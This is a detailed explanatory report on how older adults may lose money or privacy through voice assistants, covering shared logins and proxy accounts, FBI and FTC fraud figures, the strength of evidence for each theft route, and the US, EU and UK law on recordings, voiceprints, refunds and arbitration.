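Many helpers use the older person's login. Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers (2022), in *Unofficial Proxies*, found that people who help older adults with online banking often know the older person's login details. In a survey of 42 people, Latulipe and Havens (2024), in *Password sharing is common for older adults*, found that older people often share banking passwords because banks have not given them a better way to get help. *Beyond the Unofficial Proxy* (2025) describes similar arrangements in Britain. Younger people share passwords too. In a survey of 208 adults,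 Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Account Password Sharing in Ordinary Situations and Emergencies*, found that those aged 18 to 24 were more likely than those over 65 to do so in ordinary situations.

When an older person and a helper share a bank password, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment, which makes fraud harder to detect. The helper can also see past transactions and the balances of other accounts, as The Fitzhugh's *Password sharing is common for older adults* points out. If the older person uses the same password elsewhere, the helper may be able to open her email or shopping account too. A niece who only pays the electricity bill could then get into the Alexa history, even though no one decided to give her access.

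There are several alternatives, which differ in how much power they give the helper.

| Arrangement | What the helper can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Almost anything the account holder can do | The company cannot tell them apart |
| Proxy account | Only the permitted tasks, using a separate login | The bank has to offer it |
| Trusted contact | Respond if the bank has a concern | The bank has to notice the problem |
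| Power of attorney | Act for the person within the terms of the document | The helper may misuse broad powers |

A proxy account limits what a helper can see and do and records who did what, according to *Designing behavioural nudges to encourage financial propriety of older adult proxies*. The researchers built a realistic prototype that also included "nudges", prompts that guide helpers without forcing them. *Proxy Accounts & Behavioural Nudges* reports a test in which 21 people described their thoughts as they used the prototype.

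The test did not measure whether proxy accounts reduce theft. Prompts might encourage an honest daughter to keep her own spending separate from her mother's, but they are unlikely to stop a determined thief. The limits and the separate record should be more effective against theft. A similar login for Amazon could let the daughter reorder groceries without letting her play her mother's recordings.

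A trusted contact has less power. An article in Generations about the work of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains that the customer names someone in advance whom the bank can approach in an emergency. This can help if she shows signs of diminished financial capacity, a decline in her ability to manage money in her own interests. The contact does not normally gain the right to move her money, which makes this safer than sharing a password but less useful to someone who needs help paying bills every week.

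### When the helper is also the risk

A daughter who helps her mother could stop her from sending money to a fake airline, but she could also learn about purchases her mother wanted to keep private, or steal from her. Latulipe and Havens believe that most helpers are honest, and refusing all help would leave many older people more exposed to strangers. But Mentis and colleagues warn that carers do not always act in the person's best interest. Families cannot assume that a relative is honest because she is affectionate.

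Dividing financial help between two people would reduce the risk of theft. A son could pay the bills while a niece received alerts about payments, so that he could not easily hide a theft. An older user with only one close relative could name a friend or an accountant as the second person. Because this gives someone else some access to her affairs, she should be able to decide what that person sees. An alert about any payment over $200 would reveal much less than a monthly list of everything she bought.

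### Teaching people about privacy

Teaching could help older people give better-informed consent, but there is little evidence that it changes what they do. The older people Frik and colleagues interviewed valued computer classes, though some found them too hard or thought they did not cover privacy properly. Frik suggests designing lessons with older people, avoiding jargon, comparing online processes with familiar offline ones, and having people practise on their own devices. Percy Campbell also supports education programmes, but neither reports whether a course led to safer behaviour.

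Mentis and colleagues mention a phishing study in which older adults without cognitive decline had difficulty identifying scams from text or video information. In another phishing study they mention, researchers developed a security toolbar for older people but could not show that it worked.

Some facts about voice assistants may be easier to teach. Sabir and colleagues showed short explanatory videos to interviewees who needed them and asked people to look up their skills in the Alexa app. One woman discovered that the "brown noise" she played was another company's skill, not part of Alexa. Seeing this in her own account may be more memorable than a general warning about third parties. However, most of the interviewees were under 35, and the researchers did not test what they remembered later.

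Several of the Echo users Lachs and colleagues interviewed said they would use the mute button once they knew about it, but people do not always do what they intend. A better test would be to visit people a month after a lesson and check whether they can mute the speaker, find their recordings and refuse an unnecessary request for their address. For someone with memory loss, a card beside the speaker might be more useful than another lesson.

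### Consent when researchers supply the speaker

A researcher who lends an older person a smart speaker has much the same control over it as a relative who sets one up. Cuadra and colleagues used a separate Amazon account for each Echo Show they lent out, so participants did not have to connect their own shopping accounts or payment cards. But the researchers could install voice apps on the devices at any time and see the usage logs, and participants needed to understand this.

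In *Privacy and Smart Speakers in Research With Older Adults*, Quinn, Chin and colleagues (2021) reviewed two studies that used Google speakers to encourage inactive older people to exercise. Fifteen people took part in a demonstration and 15 used the speaker at home. Quinn and colleagues concluded that researchers on such projects need to pay more attention to the identifying information they capture, how they handle data and what they tell participants before asking for consent. Traces of a conversation can reach app developers and other companies as well as the university, so a consent form that mentions only the research team is incomplete.

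Sabir and colleagues avoided some of these risks by showing people videos instead of having them try the skill at home, where they might have given it their real phone numbers. As a result, the researchers could not observe how people would behave with their own speakers. Excluding people with serious cognitive impairment also avoids a difficult consent process. Zou and colleagues excluded them because the team could not provide the special procedures required. But if every team does the same, companies will design assistants without evidence from some of the people who need the most protection.

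Mentis and colleagues included people with milder impairment by visiting couples at home, explaining the project and having both partners sign the consent form. One interviewer made sure each partner had a chance to speak. If a smart speaker will stay in the home for several weeks, researchers should repeat the explanation during the study and give the household something to show visitors. They should also agree at the start on a date when they will close the account and delete the recordings.

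## How much theft has been traced to voice assistants

Official American statistics do not show how much older people have lost through voice assistants. The FBI and the FTC both report very large fraud losses among people aged 60 or over, but neither publishes separate figures for crimes involving a voice assistant. The evidence about assistants comes from individual cases and researchers' tests.

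### Why the FBI and the FTC have different totals

In 2025, people aged 60 or over sent 201,266 complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and reported losing $7.748 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (2026) gives the FTC's total for reported losses in the same year and age group as only $3 billion.

| | FBI | FTC |
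|---|---|---|
| Losses reported by people aged 60 or over, 2025 | $7.7 billion | $3 billion |
| Increase since 2024 | 59% | 25% |
| People aged 60 or over who lost six-figure sums, 2025 | 12,444 | 6,769 |
| What it covers | Internet crime, including some losses by businesses | Consumer fraud, with identity theft counted separately |
| Reports that give no age | About 22% of all complaints (2025) | About 55% of fraud reports (2024) |

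The FBI contributes complaints to the FTC's database, but the FTC leaves them out of its figures for older people because the two agencies record age ranges differently (FTC, 2025). The effect can be large. For 2024, the FTC counted $159 million in older people's losses to tech support scams, while the FBI counted $982 million for tech and customer support scams combined.

The FTC's total for older people also leaves out losses reported by those who don't give their age. The same thing happens with reports to the FBI, but less often.

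The agencies also cover different crimes. According to AARP's *New FBI Report*, the FBI's figures cover internet crime, while the FTC's cover consumer scams more broadly. The FBI's total for older people includes $568 million from business email compromise, in which criminals trick people into wiring them money, often a company's. Some of these complaints came from people over 60 reporting on behalf of a business. The FTC's database also includes reports from outside the United States, including some from Canada's Competition Bureau.

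In the FTC's figures for 2025, the 6% of older people with the largest losses accounted for 70% of the money lost by older people, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). The FBI heard from nearly twice as many people with losses that large, which probably explains much of the gap between the two agencies' totals. Adding the totals together would count some victims twice, because some report to both agencies.

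Both totals rose while people were gaining new ways to spend money through assistants, but that is weak evidence that the two are connected. Investment fraud alone accounts for more than half of the increase in the FBI's figure. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that older people's losses to investment scams rose by 42% to $1.06 billion in the FTC's data. Even thousands of unauthorised takeaway orders would barely change totals of this size.

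### The losses nobody reports

An analysis of FTC surveys found that only 4.8% of fraud victims reported the fraud to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

The FTC has tried to estimate unreported losses, using a study that compared customer records from nine of its cases with the complaints in its database. The study found that 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

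In 2024, people of all ages reported $154 million in losses under $1,000 and $12.6 billion in larger losses. Dividing $154 million by 0.02 gives $7.7 billion, and dividing $12.6 billion by 0.067 gives about $188 billion. The total is roughly $196 billion, of which the FTC attributed $81.5 billion to older people.

The estimate is weakest for the largest losses. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size made up 93% of the money reported. If every victim who lost that much had complained, the estimated cost to older people would fall to $10.1 billion. The FTC's range for 2025 is a little over $13 billion to $119.5 billion.

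Thefts through a voice assistant may be especially likely to go unreported. Someone who finds an unfamiliar $40 charge will probably complain to Amazon or the bank, not the FBI. An older person with memory loss may also need help to report a theft. In 2024, about 16% of the reports made directly to the FTC about people aged 80 or over came from someone else. If the person who would normally help is the thief, there may be no report.

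### Where a theft through an Echo would be counted

The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type. Judging by its definitions, it would probably count a grandson's purchase of headphones on his grandmother's account as credit card and check fraud. People aged 60 or over made 5,200 complaints of this type in 2025 and reported losing $72 million. The case of a man whose speaker dials a fake airline would probably come under tech and customer support fraud, with 21,333 complaints and just over $1 billion in losses.

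If a thief used details from an Alexa account to open a credit card, the FBI would probably call it identity theft. Older people made 5,359 complaints of identity theft and reported losing $48.5 million, less than 1% of their total losses. Stolen details could still be important, because the FBI would count the loss under another heading if a criminal used them in an investment scam.

These categories do not set an upper limit on theft through assistants either, because some thefts would fall under other crime types and most would never be reported to the FBI.

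The FBI also labels complaints by the medium or tool involved in the crime. It has only three of these labels, which it calls descriptors: artificial intelligence, cryptocurrency and crimes against children. A complaint about Alexa+ might receive the AI label if the victim mentioned AI, but so would one about a fake video of a celebrity recommending shares.

The FTC records how criminals reached their victims. The channels it names include text messages, phone calls, email, social media and search engine results, according to dig.watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. Voice assistants are not among them. A woman who asked Siri to call her bank and reached an impostor could reasonably choose "phone call" or "search engine". About 58% of fraud complaints in 2025 specified a channel, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion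 In 2025*.

The FTC's identity theft figures are even less helpful, because they mainly show how thieves used stolen details, not how they got them. The largest category in 2025 was credit cards, with 597,770 complaints from people of all ages, followed by "other identity theft" and loans or leases. A complaint about a thief who overheard a date of birth through a speaker would be in the same category as one about a thief who bought it from a hacker, if both used it the same way.

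The official figures therefore cannot show how large this risk is. They put fraud losses in the billions but give no figure for voice assistants, so they are not evidence that assistants are either dangerous or safe.

A label for complaints involving voice assistants would help, and the FBI has shown that it can add new labels. It has no figures for AI-related complaints from older people before 2025, but for that year it counted 3,143, with losses of $352 million. However, a label only works if victims know what happened, and the FBI believes many people who lose money to investment scams do not realise that criminals used AI. Similarly, a daughter who finds a pizza charge on her card may not know that somebody ordered it through her mother's Echo.

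### Scam calls with cloned voices

News stories about AI and older victims often describe a grandparent who gets a call in which a cloned voice imitates a grandchild in trouble. This crime is real, but it does not require a voice assistant. The criminal needs a recording of the grandchild and a phone number, and the victim may have only a landline.

The FBI recorded over $5 million in losses to these "distress" scams in 2025, among victims of all ages. That figure is uncertain because a frightened person cannot easily tell a cloned voice from an actor on a bad line. It is a small part of the $893 million in losses that the FBI linked to AI, about 70% of which came from investment scams. Neither figure measures money stolen through Alexa or Siri.

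A criminal could also clone a voice from stored Alexa recordings or play a cloned voice to a smart speaker, but the FBI's total for distress scams does not show whether either has happened.

### How strong the evidence is for each route

The table below separates three kinds of evidence. A recorded loss is a report by a particular person or a government agency that money was taken. A laboratory demonstration is an attack or deception that researchers made work under controlled conditions. An expressed fear is a belief that a theft is possible, without a documented case.

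| Route | Grade | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant connects the user to a fake company | Recorded loss | Someone paid $80 for a fake Roku activation after a voice search | Victim's age unknown |
| Fraudsters offer fake help with setting up an Echo | Recorded loss | The US government seized six websites linked to fees of $99 or $149 | Number and ages of victims unknown |
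| A child orders on a parent's account | Recorded loss | A $300 order | The child may not have meant to steal |
| A relative or carer steals from an older person by voice | Expressed fear | Research on theft by relatives in general | No documented case involving an assistant |
| An attacker uses hidden or remote commands | Laboratory demonstration | Researchers placed a fake shopping order | No documented theft, and companies have fixed some of the faults |
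| A dishonest voice app collects personal details | Laboratory demonstration | Amazon approved 234 test apps that broke its rules | No documented theft of money |
| A thief uses stored recordings to steal an identity | Expressed fear | A stranger received 1,700 Alexa recordings | No reported identity theft |

The grades describe the kind of evidence, not how often something happens. Criminals may never find it worthwhile to use an attack that works in a laboratory, and a theft could be happening every week without anyone having documented it.

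Theft by a carer is the clearest example. The child's $300 order shows that someone other than the account holder can spend money by voice, but evidence of a carer stealing from an older person this way is missing.

The recorded losses also differ from the fears older people described in interviews, which were mostly about hackers breaking in. In the case that most clearly involves an assistant, someone asked it for a company's phone number and paid the criminal who answered.

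The evidence for the recorded losses is not especially strong either. The evidence for the $80 payment is one person's report to the Better Business Bureau, and the fake Echo helplines exploited people's confusion about setting up the device rather than exploiting the assistant itself.

### How many people a study would need

Researchers could avoid the gaps in the complaint figures by surveying users directly, but they would need a large sample. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 suffers a theft through a voice assistant each year. This rate is invented, because nobody has measured the real one.

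Each person then has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without a theft. If the thefts are independent, the chance that nobody in a group of 115 suffers one is 0.999^115, or about 89%. A study that followed 115 people for a year would therefore have only about an 11% chance of including at least one case.

Spangler and colleagues surveyed that many people, but only 55 were 65 or over. A year-long study of 55 people would have about a 5% chance of including a case.

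| People followed for a year | Chance of seeing at least one theft at the invented rate |
|---|---|
| 55 | 5% |
| 115 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A small study that found no thefts would be only weak evidence that they are rare. If none of 115 people had a theft in a year, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 26 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 26 times the invented rate of 1 in 1,000.

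Even 3,000 people would not be enough to measure the rate well. The researchers would expect three cases, but by chance they could easily see one or five. They would also need to notice every theft to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If half the victims never realised that an assistant was involved, the study would need about 6,000 people for the same chance.

A real problem could easily go unnoticed in the official figures. At the same invented rate, ten million older users (also an invented number) would experience 10,000 thefts a year. If 4.8% of the victims reported them, there would be about 480 reports. Even if every report went to the FBI, they would make up roughly one in 420 of its complaints from older people, spread across several crime types.

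A large survey would be cheaper than following thousands of people for a year. The FTC has already sponsored national surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of fraud. It could add a question about whether a voice assistant placed the order, found the phone number or supplied the personal details. The survey should also include people who need help answering, and someone other than their usual helper should ask them the questions.

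## Legal duties and who bears a loss

Privacy laws mostly apply to the company that runs the assistant, and payment laws mostly apply to the bank. An older woman could therefore have a good complaint against Amazon about her recordings but no way to make Amazon repay money that a carer spent through her Echo.

### Was the recording lawful in Europe?

Two European Union (EU) laws cover most of what an assistant does with speech. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how organisations use personal data, and the ePrivacy Directive controls access to information on someone's device. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how both apply in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). A court could disagree with the guidelines, but they show what regulators expect.

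Whether a company needs a customer's consent depends on what it does with the recording. When she asks for dishwasher tablets, the company can process her words without separate consent because it can't fill the order otherwise. It cannot use the same justification to train its software on the recording, since the assistant already works without that training. It always needs her consent to build an advertising profile. The company should also ask about each purpose separately, so that agreeing to human review doesn't sign her up for voice recognition.

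Recordings from accidental activations are the hardest to justify. The EDPB considers it highly unlikely that a company could treat an accidental activation as valid consent, and recommends deleting the recording immediately if a reviewer finds it. But if neither software nor a reviewer flags the mistake, the recording may stay in the customer's account.

The EDPB also objects to companies keeping recordings until the customer deletes them. Under the GDPR, a company must set its own time limits, even if it offers a delete button. The indefinite storage that De Clark and colleagues found in their Canadian audit would be hard to defend by this standard. After a customer asks for deletion, a company may still keep the minimum proof of purchase needed for tax purposes.

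The company must inform everyone whose speech it processes, not only the person who set up the device. The EDPB admits that this could be especially difficult. It names elderly people among the vulnerable users for whom clear signals matter, and recommends that a device use both light and sound to show when it is sending audio, since a light alone would not help a blind user.

Stricter rules apply to voiceprints, the stored descriptions of how people's voices sound. A company needs explicit consent to identify someone by voiceprint and should offer another method to anyone who refuses. The EDPB recommends creating and comparing voiceprints only on the device, and only starting the check when the user needs it, such as when she opens a banking app. Otherwise the software may also analyse the voices of visitors who don't know about it. Companies should check that accuracy is similar across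 demographic groups. Older users can't judge this from Amazon's customer instructions.

When a customer uses a bank's voice app, the bank is responsible for the data it needs to provide the service. If the assistant's maker reuses that data to improve its own software, it becomes responsible for that use. A customer who wants her data deleted may therefore have to ask both companies.

These rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It would move some of the rules on device access from the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. It would also let companies use biometric data to verify someone's identity if that person alone controls the means of verification, according to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR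 and ePrivacy*. A voiceprint kept only on the customer's own phone might qualify, but one in Amazon's cloud probably would not.

EU member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. They want to keep the ePrivacy framework but add situations in which companies do not need consent, and they want to attach safeguards to the biometric exception, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. Until the two sides agree, the existing laws apply.

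### Voiceprints in Illinois

In the United States, a user's rights depend on which state she lives in. Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if these are greater (Levine, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*). An Illinois user can therefore sue without proving that a thief used her voiceprint.

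Customers enrol in Alexa's Voice ID by reading prompted phrases aloud, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025). In a case that began in 2019, Alexa users accuse Amazon of turning these phrases into voiceprints without the required notice and consent. Amazon denies the allegations.

In November 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. The class has roughly 1.2 million people, according to Law360's *Wilcosky v. Amazon.Com, Inc. et al*. Damages for one negligent violation per person would total about $1.2 billion. This gives Amazon a strong reason to settle, but the judge has not decided whether Amazon broke the law.

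A first mediation in February 2026 failed, and in March an appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the class. Levine reported that, as of 7 October, there was no settlement and nothing for users to claim. The two sides were due to meet a mediator again on 29 October and report to the court a week later. It is unclear whether the second session produced an agreement.

In a separate Illinois case, Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026) alleges that Amazon's own terms name the Illinois law and require business customers to comply with it when they use Amazon's biometric services. If that is true, Amazon would find it harder to argue that it did not know the law could apply to voice software.

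When a family sets up Voice ID for someone else, the law requires the release to come from the person whose voice it is or from her legally authorised representative. A daughter who taps "agree" on her own phone while her mother reads the phrases may not have given a valid release.

### What Google and Apple agreed to pay

Users also sued Google, alleging that its assistant recorded people when nobody had said the wake word and that Google used and disclosed the recordings, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*. They also accused Google of using private conversations to target advertisements, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied the allegations but agreed to pay $68 million to settle, and the court did not decide who was right.

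The users' lawyers could ask for a third of the money and up to $1.6 million in expenses. That would leave about $43.7 million, before administrative costs, for a class that numbered 30 million people in 2025, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*. Only people who filed a claim would be paid, so individual payments could still be noticeable.

The Google Assistant settlement divides the money by points. A claimant gets four points for each Google device they bought, up to three, while someone whose speech Google recorded by mistake gets one point. The administrator's early estimate was $8 to $20 a point, according to Levine (2026), in *Google Assistant $68M Settlement*, so a person who bought one speaker might get $32 to $80.

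This formula does not suit older people whose relatives set up their speakers. The one-point payment is for people whose own Google account was linked to a device, and for members of their household. If a mother lives alone with a speaker on her daughter's account, the daughter could claim for buying it, but the mother seems to be in neither group, even if the speaker recorded her for years.

Claimants had to submit a signed form, online or by post, by 27 August 2026. Class members who did nothing would get no money and, if the judge approved the settlement, would lose the right to sue Google over the same claims. The final hearing was due on 1 October. In late September there was still no payment date, so users had received nothing.

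Apple agreed to pay $95 million over similar accusations about Siri, according to Parameter's *Google settles voice assistant privacy lawsuit for 68 million*. Apple also denied wrongdoing. Users could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices, or $100 in total.

Amazon faces comparable claims in *Garner v. Amazon*. The plaintiffs in this class action allege that Alexa recorded private conversations not meant for it, in breach of federal and state wiretapping laws, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side. The FTC's 2023 case over deletion ended in a $25 million penalty, which went to the government, not to users. All of these cases are about privacy, and none would repay a customer for a fraudulent purchase.

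### Who repays a carer's spoken order?

Suppose a paid carer tells an older American woman's Echo to order headphones for the carer, and Amazon charges the woman's debit card. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, her bank must normally refund an "unauthorised" transfer, meaning one that somebody else started without her authority and that gave her no benefit. The bank can't refuse on the grounds that she was careless, for instance by leaving her voice code on a note beside the speaker.

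A customer who delays reporting a theft may have to bear more of the loss. If a thief used a lost or stolen card or code, she may have to bear $50, or up to $500 if she waits more than two business days after discovering the problem to report it. She also needs to report an unauthorised charge within 60 days of the bank sending the statement. After that, she may have to bear the loss from any further thefts that an earlier report would have prevented. The bank must allow extra time for a good reason such as a hospital stay, but someone who can't read her statements could have difficulty getting an extension.

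A separate law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. A family worried about visitors could therefore set the Amazon account to charge a credit card by default instead of a debit card.

The bank may argue that the carer had permission. Under Regulation E, a customer who gives someone her card or code is responsible for everything that person spends, even if it is more than she agreed to, until she tells the bank to stop accepting their payments. If the woman told the carer her voice code so that the carer could order groceries, the bank might treat the headphones as authorised too. She would have a stronger case if the carer had only overheard the code.

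Who bears the loss is less clear if the smart speaker required no code and accepted orders from anyone. Leaving voice purchasing on may not be the same as giving a visitor access to a bank account. If the card belongs to the woman's daughter, the daughter must dispute the charge, even though she did not hear the order and may not know who gave it.

British rules on unauthorised payments are broadly similar. The bank must refund the customer promptly and can make her bear no more than £35 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. She must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

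After refunding a disputed card payment, a bank often recovers the money from the seller. A hotel that takes a booking through Alexa+ could therefore bear a loss caused by a weakness in Amazon's checks.

### Who repays money sent to an impostor?

Suppose a man asks his speaker to call an airline and reaches a criminal. If he reads out his debit card number and the criminal uses it, Regulation E normally treats the payment as unauthorised, even though he gave up the number himself. If the same lie instead persuades him to send the money from his own banking app, he has authorised the transfer, and American law gives him no general right to a refund.

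The United Kingdom has gone further for bank transfers. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most individual customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam. If the man sent £4,000 and was not grossly negligent, he would get at least £3,900 back, or all of it if he was vulnerable in this way.

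| What happened | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A carer orders by voice without permission | Bank normally refunds, subject to reporting deadlines | Bank normally refunds all but £35 at most |
| A user reads out card details and an impostor makes the charge | Bank normally refunds | Bank normally refunds, unless the user was grossly negligent |
| A user sends the impostor a bank transfer | No general right to a refund | Refund of up to £85,000, with some exceptions |
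| A user buys gift cards for the impostor | No equivalent protection | Outside the reimbursement scheme |

The British scheme covers transfers between UK accounts, not card payments, gift cards or money sent abroad. It would have done little for several of the people described earlier who reached impostors, because the criminals asked for gift cards or charged a card. Credit card customers in either country may be able to dispute a charge for a service they never received. This is harder if they signed a form approving the payment, as Hannon did for the fake airline.

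Neither country's payment rules require the assistant's maker to help cover a loss solely because its software found the wrong number. The British scheme splits the cost between two payment firms, which had some chance to notice a suspicious transfer. Amazon, Google or Apple may have had an earlier chance to prevent the loss by not connecting the call.

### Protections specifically for older customers

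Under Rule 2165 of FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, a firm that reasonably suspects financial exploitation can temporarily stop money from leaving the account of a customer who is 65 or over, or of a younger adult whose impairment prevents them from protecting their own interests. The first hold can last up to 15 business days, and the firm can extend it in some circumstances. Firms must also ask customers to name a trusted contact.

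Several states, including Texas and Washington, let banks delay or refuse suspicious transactions involving older or vulnerable customers. The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects financial firms and their trained staff from being sued for reporting suspected exploitation to the authorities. These laws mainly permit banks to act and do not guarantee customers a refund if the bank fails to notice the exploitation.

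British banks can delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, whatever the customer's age. Old age alone does not make a customer vulnerable under the reimbursement scheme. The test depends on personal circumstances, so a 45-year-old whose husband has just died might qualify.

These holds suit large transfers, such as a widow's attempt to move her savings. They are unlikely to catch a $60 takeaway order, which looks like any other card payment. None of these rules requires a voice assistant's maker to pause a purchase or call a trusted contact. The EDPB's guidelines apply to assistant makers, but the passage that mentions elderly people is about keeping users informed and does not cover repayment.

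### Can the user sue Amazon?

Since 14 August 2026, Amazon's terms have required most American customers to take disputes to private arbitration, where an outside adjudicator decides the case. The terms also bar class actions. Customers can still go to a small claims court, where damages are typically limited to a few thousand dollars, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s New User Agreement Seeks to Curb Class-Action Suits* (2026). That limit should cover most unwanted voice purchases, if the customer is willing to argue the case.

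Amazon had dropped a similar arbitration requirement in 2021, after Alexa users filed around 75,000 arbitration claims accusing it of recording them without consent. Companies often have to pay fees to start each arbitration, so thousands of claims can cost them millions of dollars. To limit this cost, Amazon's new terms treat 25 or more cases about the same matter within six months as a "mass arbitration", to be resolved in batches, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Reinstates Binding Arbitration, Bars Class-Action Lawsuits* (2026).

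Amazon describes arbitration as fast and cost-effective. It will pay most of the costs, but customers must first complete a separate dispute process (Morton, 2026, *Amazon Reinstates Arbitration, Class Action Waiver After Costly Mass Claims*). An older woman with a $2,000 complaint might prefer arbitration to several years of litigation. But few people would start any legal process over a ten-second recording, and a class action is often the only realistic way to pursue a claim that small. The new terms do not affect the Illinois case because they exclude disputes that began before 14 August.

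The terms took effect immediately, and Amazon told customers that continuing to use its services would count as agreement (Vimal, 2026, *Amazon restores binding arbitration and blocks class-action suits*). By this reasoning, even asking Alexa for the weather could waive a customer's right to join a class action. A judge may still have to decide whether the terms bind a particular person, such as the mother in the first example, who uses the Echo every day but never had an Amazon account or received the email. Her daughter accepted Amazon's terms for her, but a court might decide that a daughter can't waive her mother's right to sue.

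Arbitration may also make harm harder to count. The parties usually do not publish the result, so if a customer won compensation for a carer's purchases, researchers might never hear about it.

### Should assistant makers have stricter duties?

The best argument for stricter duties is that the company that designs the checks should help pay for the losses when they fail. Amazon decides whether voice purchasing is on by default, whether the software checks who is speaking, and how many questions it asks before a payment. If the bank or a hotel bears the loss from a bad purchase, Amazon has less reason to add a check that might put customers off.

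In Britain, the bank that receives a fraud victim's payment pays half of any reimbursement, so it has a financial reason to look for criminals among its own customers. If the maker of an assistant had to pay part of the loss when its software connected someone to a fake bank, it would have a similar reason to verify phone numbers.

Stricter duties could make assistants worse for the people the duties are meant to protect. A company worried about refunds might demand a phone approval for every order, which would shut out people who can't use a screen. It might collect more voiceprints to prove who placed an order, or refuse to let customers with memory loss buy anything by voice. Some customers would also falsely claim that a visitor had placed their orders.

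Responsibility is harder to assign when the assistant connects someone to an impostor, because a criminal planted the phone number, a search engine may have ranked it highly, and the bank may have ignored signs of fraud. No one knows how often this happens, so a government could impose expensive rules that prevent very few losses.

Cost is also central to the European debate, where ministers argue that simpler data rules will reduce the burden on businesses while keeping high privacy standards. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb objects that member states have created "massive loopholes for AI". Looser privacy rules could leave users with less control over the recordings they might need to dispute a stolen payment, though they would not directly change who repays it.

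A narrow duty seems easier to justify than liability for every scam. If a company lets anyone in the room spend money without a code, a voice check or approval on another device, it could be required to refund orders that the account holder promptly disputes. It could avoid most of that cost by leaving voice purchasing off until the customer chooses a protection. Requiring the company to use bank-supplied numbers when its assistant calls a bank would be more practical than making it repay everyone who reaches a criminal.
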